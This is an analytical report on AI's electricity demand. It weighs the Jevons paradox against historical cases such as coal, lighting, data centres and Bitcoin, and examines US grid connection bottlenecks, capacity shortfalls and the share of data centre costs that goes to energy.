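Outside analysts can't yet account for most of the electricity that AI uses. Ritchie repeats an IEA calculation that assumes people send chatbots 10 billion text queries a day, four times the number reported for ChatGPT, at a generous 1 Wh each. That comes to 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The final training runs of even the largest models reportedly take less than 1 TWh each. Ritchie thinks the largest share may go to AI that people use without asking for it, such as search summaries, advertising, translation and content moderation.

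Heavy use of agents could account for some of the gap. Ritchie describes someone who sends 24 agent requests a day at 100 Wh each, or 2.4 kWh. Ten million such people would use 8.8 TWh a year, more than twice as much as all those text queries. But nobody outside the companies knows how many people use agents this heavily.

The companies have published little about how much energy their services use per task. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain what that figure included. Google's study covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, leaving out images, video and the AI in its search engine. The study's method requires data on how much energy each model behind Gemini uses and how many prompts it answers. Google therefore has the data to calculate the app's average energy per prompt and its total energy use,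 but the study gives neither.

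## Historical cases of efficiency and total energy use

Better efficiency can make a product cheaper, so whether total energy use falls depends on how much more people then use the product. Economists have argued about this since the nineteenth century. In some cases energy use rose many times over, and in one it stayed almost flat for eight years.

### Jevons's argument about coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal use. Many people at the time expected them to make the country's coal last longer, which he called "wholly a confusion of ideas". He pointed out that an industry's coal use is the number of works times the average amount each one burns. If blast furnaces need less coal, profits rise and investors put more money into the trade. The price of iron falls, people buy more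 of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the old ones saved.

Jevons's most striking example was Scottish iron. The coal needed per ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds, while the industry's total coal use rose tenfold, so output must have grown more than 30-fold. Efficiency also opened up new uses. The engineer James Brindley had judged an early steam engine too expensive to compete with horses, wind or air unless it burned less coal. Jevons estimated that engines then became at least ten times as efficient in under a century.

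The Scottish figures don't show how much of the growth came from the coal saving, since railway builders would have wanted more iron anyway. Jevons also exempted household coal, about a third of the total, from his argument. He thought most of the coal that families saved at home would stay in the ground for later generations.

Economists now use the term "rebound effect" for the part of an expected energy saving that does not occur. If an efficiency gain is expected to save 100 units of energy but use falls by only 70, the rebound is 30%. In the Jevons paradox, also called backfire, the rebound exceeds 100% and total energy use rises.

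Modern estimates are mostly lower than that. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector of an economy became 5% more efficient. Energy use fell by 3.5% at first, a rebound of 30%, and by 2.5% in the long run, a rebound of 50%. The paper also cites an estimate of 87% for Spain. These studies concern modest improvements, though, and some economists think radical inventions like the steam engine cause much larger rebounds.

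### How strongly demand must respond

A short calculation shows when the paradox occurs. Let s be energy's share of the price of computing, and let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If hardware becomes 1% more efficient and nothing else changes, each computation takes about 1% less energy. The price therefore falls by s%, and use rises by sε%. Putting the two effects on energy together gives

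**change in total energy ≈ (sε − 1)% for each 1% gain in efficiency**

Total energy rises only if ε is greater than 1 ÷ s, and the rebound is simply sε.

If energy is the whole price, s is 1 and ε has to exceed 1 for better efficiency to raise energy use. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) describes two common mistakes. An "efficiency optimist" who expects 10% better efficiency to cut energy use by 10% assumes that ε is zero. A "lazy economist" who expects no change in energy use, because the price of energy hasn't changed, assumes that ε is 1.

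Energy makes up only about 7% of the cost of AI computing, so efficiency gains would raise total energy use only if the price elasticity of demand for computing, ε, exceeded about 14. At that elasticity, a 5% price cut would double the amount of computing people buy, which is hard to believe. Even chips that needed no energy would make computing at most 7% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.7, the highest that Fouquet and Pearson found for lighting, people would then use about 13% more computing. On this calculation, almost all of the energy saving would remain.

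### Artificial lighting

Lighting is a good test because energy was most of its price and the record is long. In Britain, the inflation-adjusted price of light fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while consumption of light rose 40,000-fold. Fouquet and Pearson calculated the price of light from fuel prices and lamp efficiency. If the whole fall in price had come from better lamps, energy use would have risen about 13-fold (40,000 ÷ 3,000). Some of the fall came from cheaper fuel, so energy use must have risen by more.

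The response of lighting consumption to lower prices changed a lot over time. During the nineteenth century, the price fell more than 30-fold and consumption rose 500-fold. During the twentieth, the price fell by up to 100-fold but consumption rose only about 80-fold. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity reached 1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s and then fell rapidly. At an elasticity of 1.7, and assuming energy was the whole price of lighting, a 1% gain in efficiency increased energy use by 0.7%, so lighting showed the Jevons paradox for a time.

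Along with efficiency gains, population growth and rising incomes increased Britain's demand for light. When the effect of income was strongest, a 1% rise in income increased demand by 3.5%. Installation costs also affected demand, since many poor households couldn't afford to install gas pipes until suppliers introduced prepaid coin meters in the 1890s.

Once people have enough light, making it cheaper does little to increase how much they use. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1996) reconstructed the price of light back to Babylonian times. According to Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, Nordhaus found that 1,000 lumen-hours, somewhat more than an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour, cost 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and less than half a second by 1992. Fouquet and Pearson cite a review that estimated the rebound for household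 lighting at 5% to 20%. Another study estimated it at 50% to 200% in poor rural households in India in the 1990s.

*Lessons from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet, 2016) finds a similar pattern for British energy services in general. As the country developed, demand for them became more responsive to income and later less so.

### Data centres from 2010 to 2018

Data centres are the usual counterexample to Jevons. Eric Masanet and four colleagues estimated their electricity use in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020). Koomey, one of the four, gives the main results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Between 2010 and 2018, the number of compute instances rose by 550%, while electricity use rose by 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh.

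A compute instance is a virtual machine, a program that acts as a separate computer but shares a physical server with others. Many servers had previously been mostly idle. Operators began running about five times as many instances on each server, so they needed only 30% more servers to run 6.5 times as many instances. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) also credits more efficient equipment and the move from small company server rooms to large cloud data centres with better cooling. Average PUE fell by 25%.

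Some of these gains are hard to repeat. An operator can fill an idle server only once, and a company that has moved its computing to an efficient cloud site can't save the same energy by moving again. One researcher told Physics World, in *Data centres risk spiralling energy costs*, that many of the gains had come from correcting "pretty egregious energy wasting practices". The 550% growth in compute instances also doesn't measure growth in FLOP, because an instance isn't a fixed amount of arithmetic.

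This case does not clearly contradict Jevons. With 2018 efficiency and 2010 demand, data centres would have used about 32 TWh a year. If demand would have grown 6.5-fold anyway, there was no rebound, and efficiency saved more than 1,000 TWh a year by 2018. If demand grew only because computing became cheaper, the rebound was about 107%, a mild case of the paradox. The actual rebound was presumably between these two values, but the totals alone are not enough to determine it.

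The flat period ended when companies began to install large numbers of AI servers. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that American data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. In 2017 the number of servers began to grow, and servers with GPUs became numerous enough to affect the total. Electricity use reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. An update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), slightly lowers the earlier figures and estimates 192 TWh for 2024.

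Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) find in *Data Centre Energy Use* that data centre energy use worldwide grew by 0.7% a year before 2018 and by 8% to 13% a year afterwards. Fan, Wilson and colleagues, in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, call 2010–2017 "efficiency-dominant" and 2020–2024 "service demand-dominant", but do not classify 2018 and 2019.

According to figures in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026), data centre workloads rose by 340% between 2015 and 2022, while their energy use rose by 20% to 70%. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 61% to 73%, but demand grew faster than efficiency improved.

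### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to the currency's public record. The computers make guesses, called hashes, and the miner who finds a valid one first receives new coins and transaction fees. When miners add computing power, the Bitcoin software makes valid hashes harder to find, so a new block still appears about every ten minutes. A miner who does more hashing earns a larger share of the reward, but the extra hashing creates no additional coins.

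Cryptocurrency mining chips became more than a hundred times as efficient in a decade, but mining's total electricity use still rose. The manufacturer Bitmain rated its first Antminer, from 2013, at about 2,000 joules per trillion hashes and its S21, from 2023, at 17.5. According to *The environmental impact of ICT*, cryptocurrency mining, most of it for Bitcoin, used 4 TWh of electricity in 2015 and between 100 and 150 TWh in 2022. Our World in Data now puts annual use at 150 to 200 TWh, about as much as AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

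Competition explains why efficiency hasn't reduced the total. As long as mining is profitable, miners add machines, and they stop when their costs have risen to the value of the reward. Their electricity use is then roughly

**energy per year = reward per year × electricity's share of costs ÷ electricity price**

If the mining reward is worth $15 billion a year and miners spend 60% of it on electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, they will use 180 TWh a year. That total doesn't depend on chip efficiency, so more efficient chips compute more hashes with the same energy, a rebound of 100%.

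This result holds only if electricity's share of costs stays constant. If new chips used less energy per hash but cost the same per hash to buy, miners would spend more of the reward on machines and less on electricity, and energy use would fall. But newer machines have also become cheaper per hash.

Bitcoin mining's energy use grew despite efficiency gains, but this is not quite a Jevons paradox, because the growth came mostly from the coin's rising price, which made the reward more valuable. Shehabi and colleagues therefore base their projections of American Bitcoin mining on scenarios for the coin's price.

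### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, but *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) still describes the cost and energy of training as a fraction of what comparable models from OpenAI and Google required.

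Many investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips and less power. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion. The American power companies Constellation Energy and Vistra fell by about 21% and 28%. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox and predicted that cheaper AI would lead to much more use.

Spending did keep rising. Google's parent company, Alphabet, increased its capital expenditure from about $52 billion in 2024 to $91 billion in 2025, and Meta from $39 billion to $72 billion. Much of that money went to data centres and their equipment. Nvidia's shares reached a new record in June.

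The investors who sold were wrong about demand, but the episode is weak evidence that the cheap model caused the growth. Three days before the shares fell, Meta announced that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, so it had planned at least $21 billion of its $33 billion increase before the sell-off. The episode shows only that a large, well-publicised gain in efficiency didn't persuade the biggest buyers to spend less. They could use the same techniques to train better models on the chips they had already planned to buy.

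### Which case AI resembles

The elasticity threshold of 14 applies only if only the energy cost falls. In AI, other costs usually fall too. Software that answers a question with half the FLOP also halves the chip time and cooling, so almost the whole price halves. If the price falls in proportion to energy use, energy's share no longer matters, and ε only has to exceed 1, as it did for nineteenth-century lighting. New chips are between these extremes because they deliver more computation per dollar as well as per joule.

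There seems to be no published estimate of the price elasticity of AI computing, but figures for 2025 allow a rough estimate of the rebound. They imply about 15 times as much AI work (three times the users, each getting five times as much) at a tenth of the energy per task. Efficiency increased total energy use only if lower costs account for more than a tenfold increase in work. If better models would have attracted the new users even without lower costs, lower costs explain at most a fivefold increase, and the rebound was at most 44%. If the new users came only because lower costs let companies offer free chatbots, and lower costs also explain the rest of the growth, the rebound was about 156%.

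| Case | Energy efficiency | Amount of use | Total energy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish iron, before 1865 | More than 3× | More than 30× | 10× | Jevons |
| British lighting, 1800–2000 | Less than 3,000× | 40,000× | More than 13× | Fouquet and Pearson |
| Data centres, 2010–2018 | 6.2× | 6.5× | 1.06× | Koomey |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | About 10× | About 15× | 1.5× | IEA |

Elasticity matters much less where power is scarce. If a company uses its whole grid connection both before and after an efficiency gain, the rebound is 100%. The rebound can exceed 100% only if the company gets more power, but better efficiency gives the company a reason to seek it. If each megawatt supports twice as much paid work, the company can afford to pay more for new connections and generators. Jevons similarly described higher profits leading to more furnaces.

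Recent writing on AI often treats the paradox as a rule. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that efficiency gains have rarely reduced total energy use, and that this total will follow demand more closely as hardware nears its physical limits. It names two conditions for a rebound, better efficiency and elastic demand. Those are enough for some rebound, but the paradox occurs only if demand grows enough to outweigh the saving. *Expert Assessment* (2025) adds indirect effects that a count of data centre electricity would miss. For example, people may spend the time a household robot saves them on travel.

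*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) warns against treating the analogy as a law, because the outcome also depends on substitutes and other costs. Its example is a company that checks 10% of its transactions and could use cheap AI to check them all, which would increase the number of checks at most tenfold. If the checks became 100 times as energy-efficient, the company would use a tenth of the energy it used before, unless it also made each check more thorough.

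People who assumed that demand would grow faster than efficiency have also made some very bad forecasts. A 1999 *Forbes* article, cited by Kamiya and Coroamă, predicted that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. By 2008, data centres used almost 2%. A 2015 paper projected that the world's data centres would use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, but by 2020 its lead author had cut that forecast to 974 TWh.

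Even so, AI in 2026 looks much more like nineteenth-century lighting than like data centres in the 2010s. Its full price is falling, and cheaper computation keeps making new uses practical, such as agents that work for hours. Total energy use is rising even though efficiency is improving quickly. Energy per AI task now falls by about 90% a year, whereas energy per compute instance fell by about 20% a year when data centres' electricity use was flat. Electricity use would level off again only if the growth of AI work slowed to match the efficiency gains.

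AI also resembles Bitcoin mining in that developers compete for a lead and tend to spend savings on more computation. But more hashing produces no extra coins, while more AI computation can produce something people want, and they may eventually have enough of it, as they did with light. The price of light took two centuries to fall 3,000-fold. At 13-fold a year, the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls that far in just over three years. Demand won't necessarily level off as quickly, because AI users can keep moving on to harder tasks.

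## Data on power supply and grid connection

Data centres can run short of power even in a country with plenty of fuel. American gas production was booming in 2025 and prices were near record lows, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. But developers lack power stations with spare output when regional demand peaks, and the wires and transformers to bring that output to their sites.

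A grid must always meet demand, so its operator plans for the few hours a year when demand is highest. Much of the grid's capacity is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. A new data centre could run on idle capacity for most of the year, but the operator won't promise it a constant supply unless the grid can also power it when demand peaks.

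### Connecting one gigawatt

A developer that wants grid power for a new AI campus applies for a connection and joins a queue, usually first come, first served. Applying has been cheap, so developers file speculative requests, or file for the same project in several places to see which site gets power first. McKinsey's *Powering AI* puts the requests at nine times the 120 GW or so of new demand in its scenario for 2030. That is about 1,080 GW, close to the figure of roughly one terawatt in TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026).

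The operator then simulates the grid at peak demand with the new site drawing its full gigawatt. If a line or transformer would overload, the operator identifies the upgrades that would prevent this and sends the developer a cost estimate. Many developers withdraw at this point. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can disrupt the studies of projects further back in the queue, which may have relied on the withdrawn project's upgrades. One repeat study raised a wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already running.

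Once a developer accepts the cost and signs an agreement, the utility starts work, but the connection can still be delayed. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis describe in *US Grid Constraints* (2026) how a utility may promise 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because it can't get transformers or high-voltage breakers sooner. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay.

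Supplying the extra gigawatt also requires building a power station. New plants go through a similar queue, and a signed connection agreement doesn't guarantee that a plant will run. Since 2020, developers on PJM, the largest American grid, have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that already had agreements. Common reasons were refused permits, late equipment and failed financing.

| Step | Time | Source |
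|---|---|---|
| Connection studies for a power plant, from request to agreement | 34 months (median, 2023) | Works in Progress |
| Gas turbine or large transformer, from order to delivery | 3–4 years, up from about 18 months | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| New gas plant, from planning to operation | At least 4 years, up from about 2 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Grid supply for a data centre in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | CSIS |
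| Construction of a gigawatt data centre | Sometimes 2 years or less | Epoch AI |

Some of these steps overlap, so the total wait is shorter than their sum. But Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt data centre can take two years or less to build, so it could stand finished for two years before a gas plant begun at the same time could supply it. Waits for transformers may be longer than the table suggests. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts them at four to five years, though that figure may cover other types of transformer.

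### Firm capacity

When grid operators plan for peak demand, they count only a power station's firm capacity, the part of its rated output they can rely on when the grid is under most strain. CSIS reports PJM's ratings as 95% for nuclear plants, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Gas is rated below coal because fuel deliveries can fail in winter storms. At these ratings, backing the 1 GW campus would take about 1.3 GW of gas plants or 7.7 GW of solar panels, before adding any reserve.

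The rated capacity of American power stations has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW. When CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country, it found that firm capacity had stayed flat or fallen, because wind and solar had replaced coal. The estimate is rough because each region rates its plants differently. The stagnation did little harm while electricity demand was also flat.

Each additional solar farm receives less capacity credit than the last because all panels produce at about the same time of day. Once solar meets afternoon demand, the grid is most likely to run short in the evening, when another panel adds no power. Prices in Texas show the shift. Between 2020 and 2025, peak solar output there rose from 4 to about 30 GW, and the price of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of the price in the most expensive hour.

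Batteries have a similar problem with duration. For example, on a grid where demand is 100 GW for eight hours every evening but rises to 104 GW for the middle four, the first 4 GW of four-hour batteries can cover the extra demand. The grid then needs 4 GW less from other plants, so the batteries earn full credit. The remaining peak is flat and lasts eight hours, so another gigawatt of four-hour batteries has to spread its energy over all eight. That lowers the peak by only half a gigawatt and earns 50% credit. Longer-lasting batteries would earn more at first, but their credit would also fall once they had covered the shortages they were suited to.

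Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, but only about 15 GW a year of firm capacity from all sources combined, rising above 20 GW by the end of the decade. They expect less than 10 GW of new gas plants a year until 2028.

### PJM's shortfall

PJM serves 66 million people in an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, including the data centres of Northern Virginia. It holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. The cost of a year's capacity rose from $2.2 billion for the year beginning in mid-2024 to $14.7 billion for the year beginning in mid-2025, according to Works in Progress.

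PJM's capacity auction for 2027/28 secured 134,478 MW of firm capacity, about 6,500 MW less than required. That left a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%. In July 2026 PJM secured 138,318 MW for the following year, 3,840 MW more (PJM, 2026). The shortfall still grew and the price hit its cap (Howland, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, 2026), so PJM's requirement must have risen by more than the new supply. The next month PJM proposed a special backstop auction to fill the gap and estimated that data centres could add 70 GW of demand by 2038 (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026).

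Some of the scarcity may come from PJM's methods. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros rebuilt PJM's planning model and argue in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (2026) that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If they are right, the official shortfall is a poor measure of the physical shortfall, although correcting the model would not speed up transformer deliveries.

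Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated spare capacity for the country as a whole by subtracting peak demand and required reserves from the firm supply in each region. They found that it was close to zero in June 2026 and forecast that it would turn negative by 2027. Reserves would then be below their targets, so a region could not take on a large new user without making its supply less reliable, though this doesn't mean there would be blackouts. SemiAnalysis sells the model behind this forecast to companies in the market, and outsiders can't check most of it. However, NERC, the industry's reliability body, has also warned of possible shortfalls within ten years in 13 of the 23 areas it assesses.

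### Forecasts of demand

The largest AI data centres are growing faster than the sector as a whole. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for a single site's computing power capacity had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year.

EPRI and Epoch AI also projected the power needs of single training runs. According to Latitude Media, the largest runs used 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and will need more than 4 GW by 2030. If past growth of 2.2-fold a year continued, they would need 5 to 8 GW, so the lower end of the projection allows for some slowdown. However, power needs would grow faster if the length of runs grew more slowly. Companies have so far limited power growth partly by letting each run take longer, but many runs now last over 100 days, and Epoch AI expects their duration to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. In EPRI's example, computation grows fourfold a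 year, and cutting the growth of duration from 26% to 15% raises the growth of power from 2.27-fold to 2.48-fold a year.

Forecasts for the whole sector differ widely:

| Forecast | What it covers | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325–580 TWh, an average of 37–66 GW | All US data centres | 2028 | eWeek |
| At least 50 GW | AI in the US | 2028 | Anthropic |
| More than 50 GW | AI in the US | 2030 | Huq |
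| 100 GW | AI data centres in the US | 2030 | Ostrovsky |
| 950 TWh, an average of 108 GW | All data centres worldwide | 2030 | IEA |

The first row is a projection that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory made in 2024 and that eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* repeats. Starting from the laboratory's later estimate of 192 TWh for 2024, electricity use would have to grow by 14% to 32% a year to reach the projected range. Anthropic made its estimate in July 2025, when it was lobbying for faster permits. Huq (2025) reports EPRI's projection, which starts from 5 GW in 2025. That starting point now looks low, because Epoch AI has since estimated that AI's worldwide capacity was about 30 GW by the end of that year, with a large share in the United States.

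Ostrovsky's and the IEA's estimates differ partly because Ostrovsky gets 100 GW by extending the trend, while the IEA accounts for shortages of equipment and chips. The IEA's figure is also an average over the year, whereas a grid has to supply peak demand.

SemiAnalysis's forecast is far higher than all of these. It expects the power capacity that American data centres add each year to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. At a constant growth rate, they would add about 240 GW over the five years, more than twice Ostrovsky's total. SemiAnalysis's forecast of a deepening shortage later in the decade depends on this growth in demand. The shortage it expects for 2027 requires much less growth, since the 21 GW forecast for 2026 already exceeds the 15 GW of firm capacity that the country adds in a year.

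### Private power stations

A developer that can't wait for the grid can build its own power plant, usually one that burns gas. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. xAI did this in Memphis, where its first data centre could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site.

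According to the IEA, on-site plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the load they serve. A grid with hundreds of power stations is barely affected when one fails, but an isolated campus needs its own spare capacity. Developers also add batteries to handle sudden swings in AI servers' demand. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has over 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, or at least 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Some of the difference powers the cooling, and the rest is spare.

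Developers can reduce the cost by accepting more interruptions. Data centres traditionally aimed to run 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's AI sites aim for 99%, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators.

Orders for on-site power equipment have surged. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (2026), Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros count 75 GW of firm orders for AI sites, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026. Yet they expect on-site plants to be powering only about 3 GW of American computing equipment by the end of 2026. If developers overbuild as much as the IEA expects, the equipment ordered could serve 44 to 58 GW of demand. The IEA thinks on-site gas may power just 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, and it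 found through satellite tracking that only about a fifth of American projects had started clearing land or building.

Holbrook and colleagues describe several reasons why an order may never become a working plant. A plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Lenders want a customer's contract before they provide the money, the customer wants a credible schedule, and the developer can't offer a schedule without money for equipment deposits. Pipelines run late and skilled workers are scarce. An air permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states, and the review is longer for a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year of continuous running, so developers choose their state carefully. xAI's second Memphis data centre is a few hundred metres inside Tennessee, but its power station is across the border in Mississippi, where the turbines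 could run for up to a year without an air permit.

The IEA doubts that on-site power is a faster route for the industry as a whole, because turbines are scarce too. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. SemiAnalysis implies that developers don't need the big turbines. It counts 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier, and many of these manufacturers make piston engines or fuel cells. For the IEA's 2030 range to hold, most of the 75 GW would have to arrive late or fall through. That is possible, and buyers have begun reselling turbines from failed projects, but the IEA's upper figure looks low to me given how many of the orders are binding.

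### Using less at the peak

Data centres could run without new power stations if they cut their use during the few hours of the year when the grid is most strained. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids would have room for another 76 GW if data centres used 0.25% less energy a year by partly shutting down at peak times. For one site, 0.25% is equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half power. According to Latitude Media, researchers at Duke University found room for more than 100 GW if large users were willing to cut back.

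Cutting back when power is scarce seems a small sacrifice compared with waiting several years for a connection, especially for an owner that already tolerates 88 hours of downtime. The rules are the main obstacle. Connection studies assume that every site draws full power at once, and American markets have no framework that rewards large users for cutting back during shortages, according to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*. A national total of 76 GW also doesn't show that any particular substation has room for a gigawatt.

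Texas has gone furthest in changing its rules for grid connection. Under a framework that took effect in July 2026, a site can connect at, for example, 150 MW if it lets the grid operator cut its draw to 100 MW when power lines are congested. Sites with their own power plants have another option. A 1,000 MW campus, for example, can connect if it agrees never to take more than 100 MW from the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible demand could free up tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory problems to slow its adoption.

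### Training across distant sites

The largest American power station can generate about 7 GW, but Ostrovsky notes that a leading training run could need 10 GW by 2030. A company could get past that limit by training one model across several data centres linked by fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, or a little over 800 MW per site. Google already trains across several sites up to 100 miles apart, according to TBPN Digest.

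Spreading a training run across several sites makes it easier to find enough power, because a company can use whatever spare capacity each region has. It doesn't reduce the total power needed, and the company has to apply for a grid connection at each site. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they turn to distributed training.

### Heat inside the building

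Once enough power reaches the site, the operator still has to distribute it and remove the heat. The IEA expects a single rack's peak demand to equal that of 65 households by 2027. Denser racks make heat harder to collect, though they don't increase a campus's total, and older buildings that rely on air cooling can't cool them. Meta has abandoned its earlier design and is building tent-like data centres that it aims to finish in six months, partly because its newer chips need liquid cooling.

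Dense racks need very large electric currents. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current tenfold for the same power, and cuts the heat lost in a given cable a hundredfold, so data centres are moving to high-voltage direct current. The switch takes time and depends on scarce electrical parts, but it doesn't put a fixed limit on how much computing a site can hold.

### Whether power is the binding constraint

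CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on expanding American computing. Its best evidence is that developers care more about how soon a site can get power than about the price of that power or of land, and that xAI rented mobile generators that cost far more to run than a large power station. CSIS also reports that the biggest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already owned, which would make power the binding constraint for those companies.

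Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Energy is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford to pay extra to get power quickly. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Ostrovsky adds that American electricity generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, not because the country couldn't build more. CSIS's own paper supports this point, since it reports that the United States added over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005. That is about 34 GW of firm capacity a year at PJM's rating, more than twice the current pace.

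The two sides even disagree about what is happening now. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis rejects such claims and expects 21 GW that year.

CSIS has the stronger case about the grid. Waits are long, PJM's shortfall has grown and spending more doesn't reliably shorten the queue. But events since December 2025 support Epoch AI's view of the total supply of power. The record site has kept growing, and AI companies have ordered tens of gigawatts of private generation at prices few other industries would pay. A plant costs $5 billion per gigawatt, much less than Holbrook and colleagues think the computing can earn. Most of that equipment isn't running yet, though, so it's unclear whether private plants can replace the grid on the scale the forecasts require.

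China connected 429 GW of new generation in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to Delaware Valley Journal. Most of this was wind and solar, but the 54 GW of coal and gas alone would, at PJM's ratings, provide almost three times the firm capacity that the United States now adds from all sources in a year. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI centres and reported that people there considered energy a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). Yet Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and plentiful electricity has not made up for the shortage of better chips.

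## Cost models of free electricity

Free electricity would make AI computing only about 7% cheaper. Where companies can't get enough power, though, a guaranteed supply is worth many times the electricity bill.

### A one-gigawatt data centre

Epoch AI modelled a typical AI data centre owned by a large American cloud company, with 1 GW of Nvidia GB200 servers and networking. It put the total cost of ownership at about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase cost of equipment and buildings spread over their lives.

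The model assumes a PUE of 1.14 and servers that draw 71% of their rated power on average. Electricity use is then

**1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 TWh a year**

At the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, based on what industrial customers paid in 2024, the electricity costs about $590 million, or 7% of the total.

Most of the rest is the cost of equipment. If a company buys equipment that lasts n years and pays interest at a rate r, then

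**yearly cost of each dollar of equipment = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

Epoch AI assumes an annual cost of 24 cents per dollar spent on servers and networking, and 13 cents per dollar spent on buildings, which last longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts typical spending per gigawatt of server power at $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. At those rates, the hardware would cost $7.2 billion a year and the rest $1.8 billion. The total of $9 billion is slightly more than the cost model's $8.5 billion, so the model must assume somewhat cheaper equipment. Servers are still by far the largest cost. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) estimates that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power.

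If electricity were free, the yearly cost of owning and running the data centre would fall from $8.5 billion to $7.9 billion, and each dollar would buy about 7.5% more computing. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, which gives buyers an improvement of that size about every two months. If the price of electricity tripled, the yearly cost would rise by 14%.

Energy's share also depends on how long the servers last. With a three-year life, the total rises to about $13 billion a year and energy's share falls to 4.5%. With a seven-year life, the total is about $7 billion and the share is 8%.

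### Costs the model leaves out

The model treats the price of electricity as fixed, but data centres can push it up. Ostrovsky cites a market monitor's finding that wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, with data centres responsible for up to a quarter of the increase. High prices should attract new power stations, but the response may be slow because demand forecasts are uncertain, projects can fail, and investors worry that building too many plants would push prices back down (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, *AI for AI*, 2026). Even if a data centre's whole electricity bill rose by 76%, its total cost would rise by only about 5%. The increase could matter more to households and factories, for which electricity may be a larger share of spending.

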